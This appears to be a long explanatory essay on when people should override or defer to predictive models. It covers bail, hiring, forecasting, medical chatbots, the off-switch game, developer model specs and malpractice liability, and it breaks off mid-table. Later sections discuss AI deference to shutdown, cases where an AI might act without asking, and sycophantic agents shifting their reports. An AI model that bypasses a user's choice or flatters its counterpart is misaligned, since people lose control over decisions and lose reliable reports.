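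The imitation test also had a different result here than in New York. The high-skill judges outperformed a model trained to copy their decisions, which suggests that their departures from habit reflected real private information. It is less clear what they knew. When Angelova and colleagues gave this model the other facts in the report, such as homelessness and the details of the charge, it still did only about as well as the algorithm. The high-skill judges' advantage must have come mostly from something the researchers had not recorded, or from combining the facts in ways the model missed.

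These judges also had little chance to learn about a defendant. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which was held by video and lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. A nurse who has visited a patient at home knows far more about the patient than these judges knew about a defendant. The study is strong evidence that professionals misuse small amounts of extra information, but weaker evidence about people with extensive private information.

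### Hiring managers who overrule a test

Hiring has a similar selective-labels problem, because nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers also had interviews and résumés, and could still hire whom they liked.

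Half of the companies' workers whose jobs had ended had stayed 99 days or less, and the first weeks were paid training. After a workplace adopted the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer, so the test was useful even though managers could ignore it.

Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each of 445 managers made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and a manager hires two greens and a yellow. She has made eight exceptions, one for each green she passed over for the yellow. The maximum would have been 30, if she had hired three yellows, so her exception rate is 8/30, or 27%. The average in the data was 22%.

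Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made exceptions more often hired people who left sooner, even when the applicants had similar test scores. At the companies that measured output per hour, they found no sign that these managers had sacrificed length of service for productivity. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

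The records show who was hired but not who received an offer, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned her down would look as if she had overruled the test. The researchers try to limit this problem by comparing managers at the same location, but they can't rule it out. Their comparison between managers also suggests that those who made the most exceptions often had poor reasons. A company might respond by capping exceptions, but the finding doesn't show that it would gain by banning them.

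### Overriding in order to look skilled

Bias and poor judgment are the usual explanations for bad overrides. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, shows that a worker may also override an algorithm she knows is better than she is. She may do this because her employer may question whether he needs her if she always repeats the algorithm's answer.

In Weitzner's model, a worker predicts which of two equally likely events will happen. She has a private signal, and both she and her employer see the algorithm's signal. Half the workers are high-skill, with signals more accurate than the algorithm's, and half are low-skill, with signals less accurate than the algorithm's. Each worker knows her own skill level, but the employer doesn't. He sees her prediction and the outcome, then revises his estimate of the chance that she is high-skill. She wants that estimate to be as high as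 possible.

Suppose the algorithm is right 70% of the time, high-skill workers 90% and low-skill workers 60%, with independent errors. Predictions are most accurate if high-skill workers follow their own signals and low-skill workers copy the algorithm. But then only high-skill workers would override the algorithm, and an employer who understood this would conclude that anyone who did so was high-skill, even if her prediction proved wrong. He would give a worker who agreed with the algorithm a 47% chance of being high-skill if the prediction proved right and 9% if it proved wrong. Every low-skill worker would therefore look better to the employer by overriding the algorithm, so the arrangement would not last.

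Weitzner proves that in the only equilibrium where predictions carry information, high-skill workers always follow their own signals, and low-skill workers sometimes follow theirs even when they think the algorithm is more likely to be right. With the numbers above, low-skill workers override the algorithm in about 78% of the cases where their signal conflicts with its signal, which cuts their accuracy from 70% to 62%. They don't override every time because a wrong override now counts against them.

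In this example, high-skill workers override the algorithm in 34% of all cases and low-skill workers in 36%, so an employer could not tell them apart by how often they override it. Good and bad judges in the bail data also overrode at similar rates, though mistakes alone could produce the same pattern. Weitzner accepts that mistakes may explain part of what Angelova and colleagues found.

In the model, workers care only about looking skilled. In some jobs, people worry more about blame, and an official recommendation can protect them from it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, and Albright suggests that they changed the consequences judges faced for such decisions. Someone who fears blame may follow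 an algorithm even when she has private information against it. Concern for reputation can therefore lead to too many overrides or too few, depending on whether an employer is more likely to punish workers for relying on the algorithm or for making a mistake after overriding it.

### Separate jobs for AI and radiologists

If people can't tell when to override a model, one remedy is to stop asking them to. In 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol proposed a similar change in radiology, urging hospitals to rethink having radiologists read scans with the AI's opinion beside them. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar thinks radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". This is consistent with an experiment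 by Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' decisions on average.

Rajpurkar and Topol describe three ways to divide the work. The AI can go first, for example by assembling the patient's history from medical records, and leave the interpretation to the radiologist. The radiologist can go first and let the AI draft the report and suggest follow-up. Or the hospital can allocate cases, giving some to the AI alone, some to a radiologist alone and the rest to both. A hospital might combine these, with the AI going first on overnight chest X-rays and the radiologist going first when she is teaching.

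The proposals differ greatly in how much of her private information the radiologist can use. When the AI only prepares the history, she still makes the diagnosis, so she can use everything she knows and has no AI diagnosis to override. Under allocation, a screening system might clear scans that look normal without any radiologist seeing them. If she would have known that one of those patients had worrying symptoms, that knowledge goes unused. Whether this matters depends on how often the knowledge would have changed the decision, and on how often she would have called back healthy patients unnecessarily.

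Separation can also fail when cases are assigned to the AI or a radiologist. An AI that clears normal scans must identify them from the scan and whatever records it has, so it can't set a case aside because of a fact it was never given. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programs that measure accuracy and patients' outcomes. For now, their proposal to separate the roles rests mainly on the disappointing results of having AI assist radiologists.

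### Where overrides help

An average loss from overrides does not justify banning them all if a company can predict which ones will help. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a field experiment with a retailer of automobile replacement parts, whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's stocking recommendations. The overrides reduced profitability by almost 6% on average, but they increased it for products in the growth stage, when sales are still building.

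If the tool relies on past sales, a merchant who knows the market can add a good deal to its recommendation for a new part, which has little sales history. For a part that has sold steadily for years, the history already reflects most of what she knows. The retailer can tell a product's stage before anyone overrides the tool, so it could let merchants decide on growing products and hold them to the tool's recommendation on the others. This would keep the benefit of overrides and avoid much of the loss from them.

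Similarly, the sales forecasters in the previous section did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it. A company could require a second opinion for increases but not for reductions. This rule restricts overrides by type of decision, so the company doesn't have to judge whether each forecaster's information is good.

Choosing which people may override is harder. The bail study suggests that the best judges should keep their discretion, but high-skill and low-skill judges had similar experience, political affiliations and legal training. Only a background in law enforcement predicted performance, with former police officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. A court could look at each judge's record instead, but Angelova and colleagues found most individual estimates too imprecise to rely on, even with about 600 cases per judge.

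Rules based on past patterns can't anticipate every exception. Nobody at the Allegheny County hotline could have listed "the tool's database query returned zeros" in advance as an approved reason to override. Meehl's standard leaves room for such cases. A merchant who wants to override the tool on an established product could be asked to name a specific fact that someone else can check, such as a recall of the car the part fits, rather than just a feeling that the part will sell.

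## The case for passing the person's information to the model

If a merchant can name a recall that is missing from her company's stocking tool, she could also enter it and rerun the tool. The new recommendation would use both her information and the tool's data, leaving no disagreement to settle. Asking people for their private information so that a model's prediction can include it is called elicitation. Its proponents see most disagreements as a reason to exchange information before deciding whether to follow the person or the model.

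### Averaging the two forecasts

The crudest way to include what a person knows is to average her forecast with the model's. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, combined simple statistical models with managers' forecasts in five business settings. The combination beat both the model and the manager every time. Its R², the share of variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, was on average 0.09, or 16%, higher than that of the better of the two. They also assessed a rule of thumb that weights the manager and the model equally.

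Averaging works because errors partly cancel. If a product sells 100 units, and the model predicted 80 and the manager 110, their average of 95 is closer than either. The manager can even be a good deal less accurate than the model and still improve on it. When neither forecast is biased and their errors are unrelated,

average's squared error = (model's squared error + manager's squared error) / 4

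where each squared error is a mean over many forecasts. The average therefore beats the model as long as the manager's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the model's.

The errors of two forecasts cancel less when both rest on the same data. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), which proposes a correction for this problem, points out that adding more forecasters does not remove the bias from shared information.

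A gain from averaging the manager's forecast with the model's is also weak evidence that the manager knew anything the model didn't. Franses (2011), in *Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts*, divided experts' sales forecasts into a part that a formula could reproduce and a remainder due to intuition. Evidence from 1,221 cases supported the idea that averaging can help when the first part dominates, which is when the expert mainly supplies a second model.

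When the person does have private information, averaging wastes much of it. Suppose Meehl's formula gives a 90% chance that the man will go to the cinema, and the observer who has seen his broken leg gives 1%. Their average is 45.5%, which is much too high given what the observer knows. An average also always lies between the two estimates, although the right answer may lie outside them. In the earlier example of a rare disease, the chance of disease was 6.5% after one flag and 83.1% after two, but averaging two estimates of 6.5% still gives 6.5%.

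No formula that uses only the two estimates can fix this. If the doctor and the AI flagged the patient because of the same misleading shadow on a scan, the second flag adds nothing and 6.5% is right, but the formula gets the same inputs in both cases. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a general result like this for yes-or-no predictions. They assume each party is calibrated, so events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Any rule for combining such parties' predictions that is guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate party must essentially always follow the same party's prediction.

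An exception to the rule is safe when another party is completely certain, which is close to Meehl's advice about broken legs. Doing better than that requires finding out how the parties' information combines.

### Asking only for the adjustment

One way to pass on the person's information is to ask for it directly. A company usually asks a sales planner how much a product will sell. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose asking instead how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only she has. They prove that the answers lead to more accurate predictions if people make random errors, and their experiments with students and online workers supported this.

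Passing the planner's private information to the algorithm helps because it leaves out her own reading of the data the algorithm already uses. Suppose software forecasts a product's sales from past sales and would be exactly right except for local events, which typically move sales up or down by 50 units. The planner knows about these events and typically misjudges each one's effect by 10 units, but when she estimates normal sales from the past figures, she is typically off by 40. Her forecast of total sales contains both errors. If she forecasts 560 and the software forecasts 500, the company can't tell whether the extra 60 reflects a festival or a careless reading of last month's sales.

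The company can learn from experience how much weight to give her answers. The table shows the typical error that remains when it uses the best fixed weight, assuming all these errors are unrelated. The last column shows the same for a planner who is off by 40 units on events too.

| What the company uses | Planner off by 10 on events | Planner off by 40 on events |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 50 | 50 |
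| Software and her whole forecast | 32 | 37 |
| Software and her adjustment | 10 | 31 |

Asking for the adjustment cuts the error by 22 units when she judges events well, but by only 6 when she judges them badly. If she made no random errors in reading past sales, asking for her forecast would work equally well, because the company could subtract the software's forecast from hers and recover her adjustment exactly. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that, in general, asking for the adjustment helps more as people make more random errors with shared data, helps less as they make more random errors with private data, and makes no difference for perfectly consistent forecasters.

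The sales staff in the earlier studies already adjusted their software's forecasts, and many of their increases made the forecasts less accurate. Here the adjustment becomes an input to the algorithm, which can apply only part of it. If a planner's past increases averaged 100 units but sales exceeded the software's forecasts by an average of only 40, the company can add 40 units for every 100 she proposes. This would keep her information about promotions while removing most of her optimism.

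The planner also has to know what the algorithm already uses. If the software has a calendar of festivals and she adds 60 units for one, the forecast counts the festival twice. The review *Forecasting* (2020) lists such double counting among the causes of harmful adjustments. It reports that asking people to write down their reasons can reduce needless changes. But in one experiment, neither guidance on when to adjust nor a ban on small adjustments helped.

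Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested what people do without such help. Participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own figure with the algorithm's, giving it about the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information. This raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. A planner who always averaged the two would add only 30 of the 60 extra units needed for a festival. In a week with no event, she would still move a sound forecast halfway toward her own mistaken one.

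In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which variables the algorithm used, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging and toward adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for their private information, and error fell by 34%. Both remedies are easy to apply, since a company can list a model's inputs without explaining how the model works.

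### Agreeing without sharing the facts

A doctor may notice a patient's mood or smell and be unable to describe it in a form a model can use, but she can let it affect her estimate of the risk. A theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976 suggests that exchanging estimates might be enough. It concerns two people who reason perfectly by Bayes' rule, start from the same probabilities and then observe different things. If their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, the estimates must be equal.

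John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis later showed how such people could reach agreement by announcing their estimates in turn. The hospital's model scores 100 patients at 20%. The nurse knows which of them have nobody to fetch their medicine, so she answers 60% for those patients and 10% for the rest. A model that correctly accounted for her reliability would adopt her figures and get the full benefit of her information, even though she never mentioned medicine.

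The two sides can agree without combining what they know. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin, look only at their own, and estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree immediately but learn nothing. If either had said how their coin landed, the other would have known whether the coins matched.

Aumann's result also assumes perfect reasoners, and no doctor or software reasons perfectly. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) requires only a weaker condition of both parties. In its protocol, a new case arrives each day. The model gives a prediction, the person replies with hers, and they alternate until two successive predictions differ by less than a chosen margin. Both then receive the outcome.

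This condition, called conversation calibration, requires each side's predictions to be right on average even when we group the cases by what the other side predicted just before. For example, when the doctor says 60% and the model then replies 40%, the patient must have the disease in 40% of such cases.

Under this condition, large disagreements can't go on for long. In those cases the doctor's 60% has a mean squared error of 0.28 and the model's 40% has one of 0.24. The improvement of 0.04 is the square of the gap between the two predictions, and the same is true of any reply that meets the condition. Squared error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so the number of big corrections is limited. If the chosen margin is ε and we allow a fraction δ of days on which the two sides fail to agree in time, then

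maximum number of rounds = 1 / (ε²δ)

The predictions they end with are also more accurate than either side's first predictions, and longer conversations bring larger improvements.

The bound is much less practical than it looks, because the two sides could need up to 1,000 rounds to agree within 10 percentage points on 90% of days. Real conversations might be far shorter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Collina and colleagues also describe a version in which the doctor and the model exchange only the treatments they recommend. The limit is then 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds with the same numbers, where ε now measures how much worse each side thinks the other's treatment is.

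The assumptions are harder for the person to meet than for the model. Collina and colleagues show how to convert any predictive model into one that approximately satisfies the condition, whoever it is paired with, but the doctor can't be converted this way. If she counts evidence twice when she replies to the model, her replies will be miscalibrated and the guarantee will not hold. Both sides must also learn how each case turned out, which is impossible for a judge who jails a defendant.

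Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, ask when exchanging predictions also combines the underlying information. They compare the final predictions with the best rule, from some class of rules, that could use both parties' facts. The final predictions do about as well as that rule if the class meets what they call a weak learning condition. The condition requires that whenever a rule using both parties' facts beats a constant guess, some rule using only one party's facts also beats it, even if only slightly. The coins fail this condition because a rule that uses only one coin can't beat a constant guess.

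Linear rules, which add up facts with fixed weights, do meet this condition. If the parties keep exchanging predictions over enough cases, their average squared error becomes at least as low as that of the best linear rule using all their facts together. For this guarantee to hold, when we group the cases by the two latest predictions, each party must do as well within each group as the best rule based on its own facts, which is a stronger requirement than calibration. *Collaborative Prediction* also proves that conversation is necessary by constructing a case in which no formula applied to the parties' separate best predictions can match the best linear rule.

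But matching the best linear rule may leave a lot out. Suppose having nobody to fetch medicine is dangerous only for patients on a certain drug, and the hospital's records show who takes it but the nurse doesn't know. The danger depends on the combination of the two facts, so a rule that adds up their separate effects will underestimate it for the patients at risk and overestimate it for others.

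*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas with pairs of AI agents. Each agent saw a different part of the same maze, and the two exchanged short messages before choosing a move. In some trials a message named only a proposed move, and in others it gave a probability for each possible move.

Probabilities should work better than recommendations because a recommendation doesn't show how close the decision was. If a hospital's model recommends a visit only when a patient's risk is above 30%, a nurse who sees only "no visit" can't tell whether the risk is 25% or 5%. She therefore can't tell whether a fact the model lacks should change the decision. A fact that doubles the odds would raise 25% to 40%, which is enough for a visit, but would raise 5% only to about 10%.

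The language models' stated probabilities were badly calibrated, so they were often no more useful than bare recommendations. When Shi and colleagues corrected the probabilities using the agents' record on earlier mazes, performance improved consistently across the models they tested.

Shi and colleagues also show how to undo some kinds of sycophancy. In their theoretical model, a sycophantic agent shifts its report toward the other agent's latest report. Suppose the first agent reports 70%, which is 20 points above even odds, and the second always shifts its report by half that amount. If the evidence supports 40%, the second agent will report 50%. Anyone who knows the size of the shift can subtract it and recover the 40%. But a single conversation with an unfamiliar user provides no record from which to learn the size of the shift. The experiments paired AI agents with each other, so they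 leave open whether people's stated probabilities can be corrected in the same way.

### Telling a chatbot

Most people who consult a language model describe their situation in words, so they can tell it the private fact itself instead of exchanging probabilities with it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of how well this works. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search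 or their own knowledge.

The participants had facts about the case that the model lacked, but most of them had less medical knowledge than the model. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, worse than the control group. They chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

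Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answer could be. One user seems to have withheld facts to test the model's suggestions against them.

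Missing information explains only part of the failure. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they had the whole scenario. Some of that drop came from the models misreading what users wrote. The larger drop, from 69% to under 35%, came after a relevant condition had appeared in the conversation. The models offered 2.21 conditions on average, only about a third of them correct, and users were poor at picking out the right ones. Passing information to a model does little good if the person can't tell which of its suggestions are right.

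The trial probably overstates the problem for today's models, since Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024. Newer models may ask for missing symptoms more often and give clearer answers. But participants had the symptoms written out for them, whereas a real patient has to notice her symptoms and decide which to mention, possibly while in pain.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) gives a more favorable picture of conversation. It analyzed 11,008 answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered some questions alone and then others with one of two older language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Both combinations achieved complementarity, raising people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage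 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama.

People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not simply copying the models. Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. Those people gained almost entirely by accepting the AI's answer when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

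The contrast suggests that being able to reply helps people catch an AI's errors, but it doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. The two datasets involved different people, tasks and AI systems, and nobody randomly assigned people to converse or to receive one-way advice. Participants also held no assigned private information, since they and the AI worked on the same questions. The gains therefore show that conversation can combine different abilities, but not that it conveys private facts. In Bean's trial, where conversation had to convey such facts, it often failed to do so.

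Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate how far each user's messages took account of what information the AI had and what it could do. Users with higher ratings did better with the AI but no better alone. Someone who keeps track of what information an AI has is better placed to notice which private facts it lacks. The result is a correlation, though, and the ratings may partly reflect how well the messages were written.

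### What people can't or won't hand over

Tacit knowledge is the most obvious obstacle to eliciting what a person knows. A teacher who senses that a pupil is frightened may not be able to say which gestures made her think so. The agreement protocols partly get around this, because she can raise her estimate of the risk without explaining why. But the model then has to learn how much weight to give her estimates, which takes a record of many cases with known outcomes. A new teacher has no such record, and neither does an experienced one in an unusual situation.

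Privacy can also be a reason not to share. *Collaborative Prediction* notes that laws and contracts may forbid one party to give its data to another, as in healthcare, and offers the exchange of predictions as an alternative. But predictions can also reveal private information. If the nurse answers 60% for patients with nobody at home and 10% for the rest, anyone who knows these figures can tell which patients have nobody at home. Shi and colleagues rely on the same property in their theory, where a single probability can reveal everything the two sides have learned so far. A patient who told the nurse about her family in confidence might object to the nurse sharing either that information or a prediction based on it.

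Asking also takes time. In the earlier hospital example, the nurse's knowledge was worth $60 per patient when the fact multiplied the odds of return by 6. If finding out took more than $60 of her time per patient, asking about every patient would cost the hospital more than it was worth.

The hospital can save money by asking the nurse only when her answer could change the decision. Suppose the fact has the same effect at every level of risk. A patient scored below about 7% by the model should not get a visit even if she has nobody to fetch medicine, and one scored above about 49% should get a visit even if she has somebody. The hospital therefore needs to ask only about patients in between. This works because the hospital already knows which fact to ask about and how much it matters. The nurse would still need a way to volunteer facts nobody thought to ask about.

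People who could volunteer a fact may not realize that it matters. Bean and colleagues compare the problem to a medical consultation, in which the doctor asks questions because patients often don't know which symptoms are important. A chatbot can also ask questions, and a well-chosen one may recover a symptom that the user left out. Professionals may instead leave out a fact because they assume the model already has it. A nurse may know that a patient needs help with her medicine, for example, but not mention it because she thinks it is in the records the model uses. The hospital could prevent that mistake by showing the nurse a list of the model's inputs, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did for their participants.

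## The case for letting users decide whatever the model predicts

Even a model with every medical fact about a patient might be unable to determine whether she should have an operation. Suppose it predicts that she will live four years with the operation, all of them in pain, or three pain-free years without it. The right choice depends on how she weighs years against pain, which her medical records don't show. If she values a year in pain at 90% of a pain-free year, the operation gives her the equivalent of 3.6 pain-free years, so she should have it. At 60%, it gives her the equivalent of only 2.4, so she should refuse.

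Users' knowledge of their own goals is a reason to let them decide even if the model predicts outcomes better than they do. Another reason is that people are entitled to run their own affairs, and those who must answer for a decision have a claim to the authority to make it.

### Goals as private information

A user's private information can be a fact, which changes the probability of an outcome, or a goal, which changes the decision threshold. In the operation example, the patient should go ahead only if a year in pain is worth more than 75% of a pain-free year to her, because three years divided by four is 0.75. A more accurate forecast might change that percentage, but it can't establish whether she values a year in pain above or below it.

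Her goals matter most when the options are close. If the model predicted four years with the operation and one without it, the threshold would fall to 25%. Most patients would probably choose the operation, and the model could recommend it with little risk of going against what they want.

A lender who approves a risky loan to keep a long-standing client has information that a model trained only to predict default lacks: he knows which decision serves his aims. If the bank judged his override only by whether the client repaid, it would ignore the value of keeping the client.

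The patient could try to tell the model her goals, as she would a fact. But people often find it hard to put a number on a year in pain, and may not know what they prefer until they face a real choice. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) assumes that a person can't write down her goals correctly, so a machine has to learn about them partly from what she chooses.

### When an AI should ask before acting

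Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised their game to study when a machine would let a person switch it off, but it applies to any assistant that must choose between acting and asking. The AI tries to do what is best for the user but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and wait for her to allow or forbid it.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and doing nothing is worth 0. The user knows which it is, but she gives the wrong answer at a rate of e. Then

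value of acting at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

value of asking = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Asking a user who never errs is worth 6, because she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. Asking is better than acting as long as the user's error rate, e, is below 0.4, so the AI should consult even a user who is wrong a third of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the user always chooses correctly, the AI never does better by bypassing her, however confident it is. Her choice is evidence about what is good for her, so they compare the result to the theorem that free evidence can't hurt an ideal reasoner. The result also applies when the user knows facts the AI doesn't. They note that an AI that knew a person's goals exactly might still lack a key piece of information and do something she knows to be disastrous.

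The same arithmetic shows when this argument fails. If the AI thinks the action is good with probability p, and the stakes are equal on both sides, asking beats acting only when

e < 1 − p

Asking the user helps only if she is wrong less often than the AI would be if it went ahead without asking. At p = 0.95, she must be wrong less than 5% of the time. The argument from goals therefore still compares the user's accuracy with the AI's, but about what is good for her. She may know much better than the model whether an extra year in pain is worth having, even if she is much worse at forecasting her survival. The argument will weaken if AI systems learn their users' preferences well.

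A fixed error rate is probably too harsh on users, because people tend to take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with

chance of a wrong answer = 1 / (1 + exp(stake / β))

where β measures how error-prone the user is. If β is 5, she errs 45% of the time when the stake is 1 and only 12% of the time when it is 10. The AI then has more reason to ask her about important decisions than about trivial ones.

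Some users can't judge a system's decisions at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler couldn't tell if it was driving badly, so it would be irresponsible to give him an off switch.

A designer might try to make an AI defer more by keeping it unsure of what its user wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that an AI needs such uncertainty to keep deferring to imperfectly rational people. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI with more doubt than its evidence warrants becomes less useful. Their game also ignores the time and annoyance that questions cause the user. If we subtract 1 per question for these, the value of asking in the example falls to 5 − 10e, and asking is worthwhile only if she errs less than 30% of the time.

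*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the AI also has information the user lacks, it is sometimes best for the AI to act without asking, even if the user is perfectly rational. In one example, an AI has code for deleting files that works properly on only one of two operating systems, an older one and a newer one. The AI knows which system the code suits, and only the user knows which system she has. If the AI always asks, the average payoff is 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the AI runs code for the older system without asking, since a mismatch there does little damage, and asks only about code for the newer system, where a mismatch can crash her computer. But if the AI can tell her everything it has observed, it no longer has a reason to act without asking, because she can decide using both sets of information.

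### The authority to decide

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill defended individual choice partly by arguing that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. He also argued that society may force a person to act against her will only to prevent harm to others, not for her own good.

The argument from authority matters most when the AI knows better than the user. Suppose the AI is 95% sure that an action is good for her, and she would give the wrong answer 10% of the time. With the same stakes as before, acting at once is worth 9 and asking is worth 8.5, so in the off-switch game the AI does better by acting without her. Someone who accepts the argument from authority would still have the AI ask, arguing either that her right to choose is worth the lost 0.5 or that the calculation omits what she loses when the AI decides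 for her.

Letting users decide also suits the many people who may care more about a good result than about having chosen it, because they can hand the decision over. For example, a user can tell an assistant to book the cheapest flight without checking with her. Delegating is still her choice, and she can take it back. An assistant that assumed her permission would deprive her of that choice and of the chance to reverse it.

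Professionals also have a claim to authority because they must answer for what they decide. A doctor may have to defend a treatment to the patient, to her hospital and in court. Johns Hopkins University researchers cited in the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) noted that people consistently see doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. If a hospital made its doctors carry out an AI's recommendations, they would take the blame for choices they had no power to change.

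This argument supports letting the doctor decide only while she is accountable for the decision. The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, has drafted a model state law that would license companies to deliver care through AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that the license could cover AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a human supervising each case, and that the service would have a provider–patient relationship with the people it treats. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions, which did not pass. If such a company took full responsibility for its AI's mistakes, accountability would no longer be a reason to have a doctor decide. The patient would still have the right to refuse treatment.

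### What developers ask of their models

The main AI developers have published rules that bear on what a model should do when it disagrees with its user, and none of the provisions below makes the user's authority depend on how well she predicts. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Users direct the model's work within limits that OpenAI and application developers set, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revised spec also calls for models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, so an assistant that hid its disagreement would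 not meet that standard.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new Model Spec similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples teach little about difficult cases because several rules already settle the answers. A patient who refuses a treatment that the model strongly favors would be one such difficult case.

In Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith want the model to point out when a course of action seems mistaken but still respect the final decision of the person it is working for. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, the model should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favor autonomy.

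Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These provisions protect people's power to stop an AI, but don't require it to carry out their choices. A model that stopped work whenever it disagreed with a user would still comply.

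All three documents describe what the companies want, but their models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully meet the new Spec, according to a Reuters report carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). When Microsoft published its draft, it had not yet used it in training.

### How liability discourages overrides

A doctor who has the authority to override an AI may still be afraid to do so. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits against radiologists who had missed something on a scan. For a missed brain bleed, Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, and 50% did when an AI had also missed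 the bleed. When the AI had found the bleed, 72.9% did, as Bettelheim reports. In the other lawsuit, over a missed lung cancer that an AI had found, 78.7% sided with the patient.

The radiologist was wrong in every one of these cases. Although it may seem reasonable, judging a doctor more harshly for missing a bleed after an AI has pointed it out can also discourage correct overrides, because she has to decide before she knows whether she is right.

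Suppose an AI flags a mark on a patient's lung as possible cancer. The radiologist has learned from the patient that it is a scar from an old infection, and she is nearly certain that no further test is needed. Skipping the test brings her no legal benefit if she is right, and if she is wrong, the AI's warning will count against her in court. Ordering it protects her either way, while the patient bears the worry and perhaps the cost. Bernstein is concerned that doctors will practice this kind of defensive medicine. His co-author Grayson Baird describes the same incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

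Treatment decisions show a similar penalty. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected this advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table rearranges the average ratings from 1,202 American adults by the dose the patient received.

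| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
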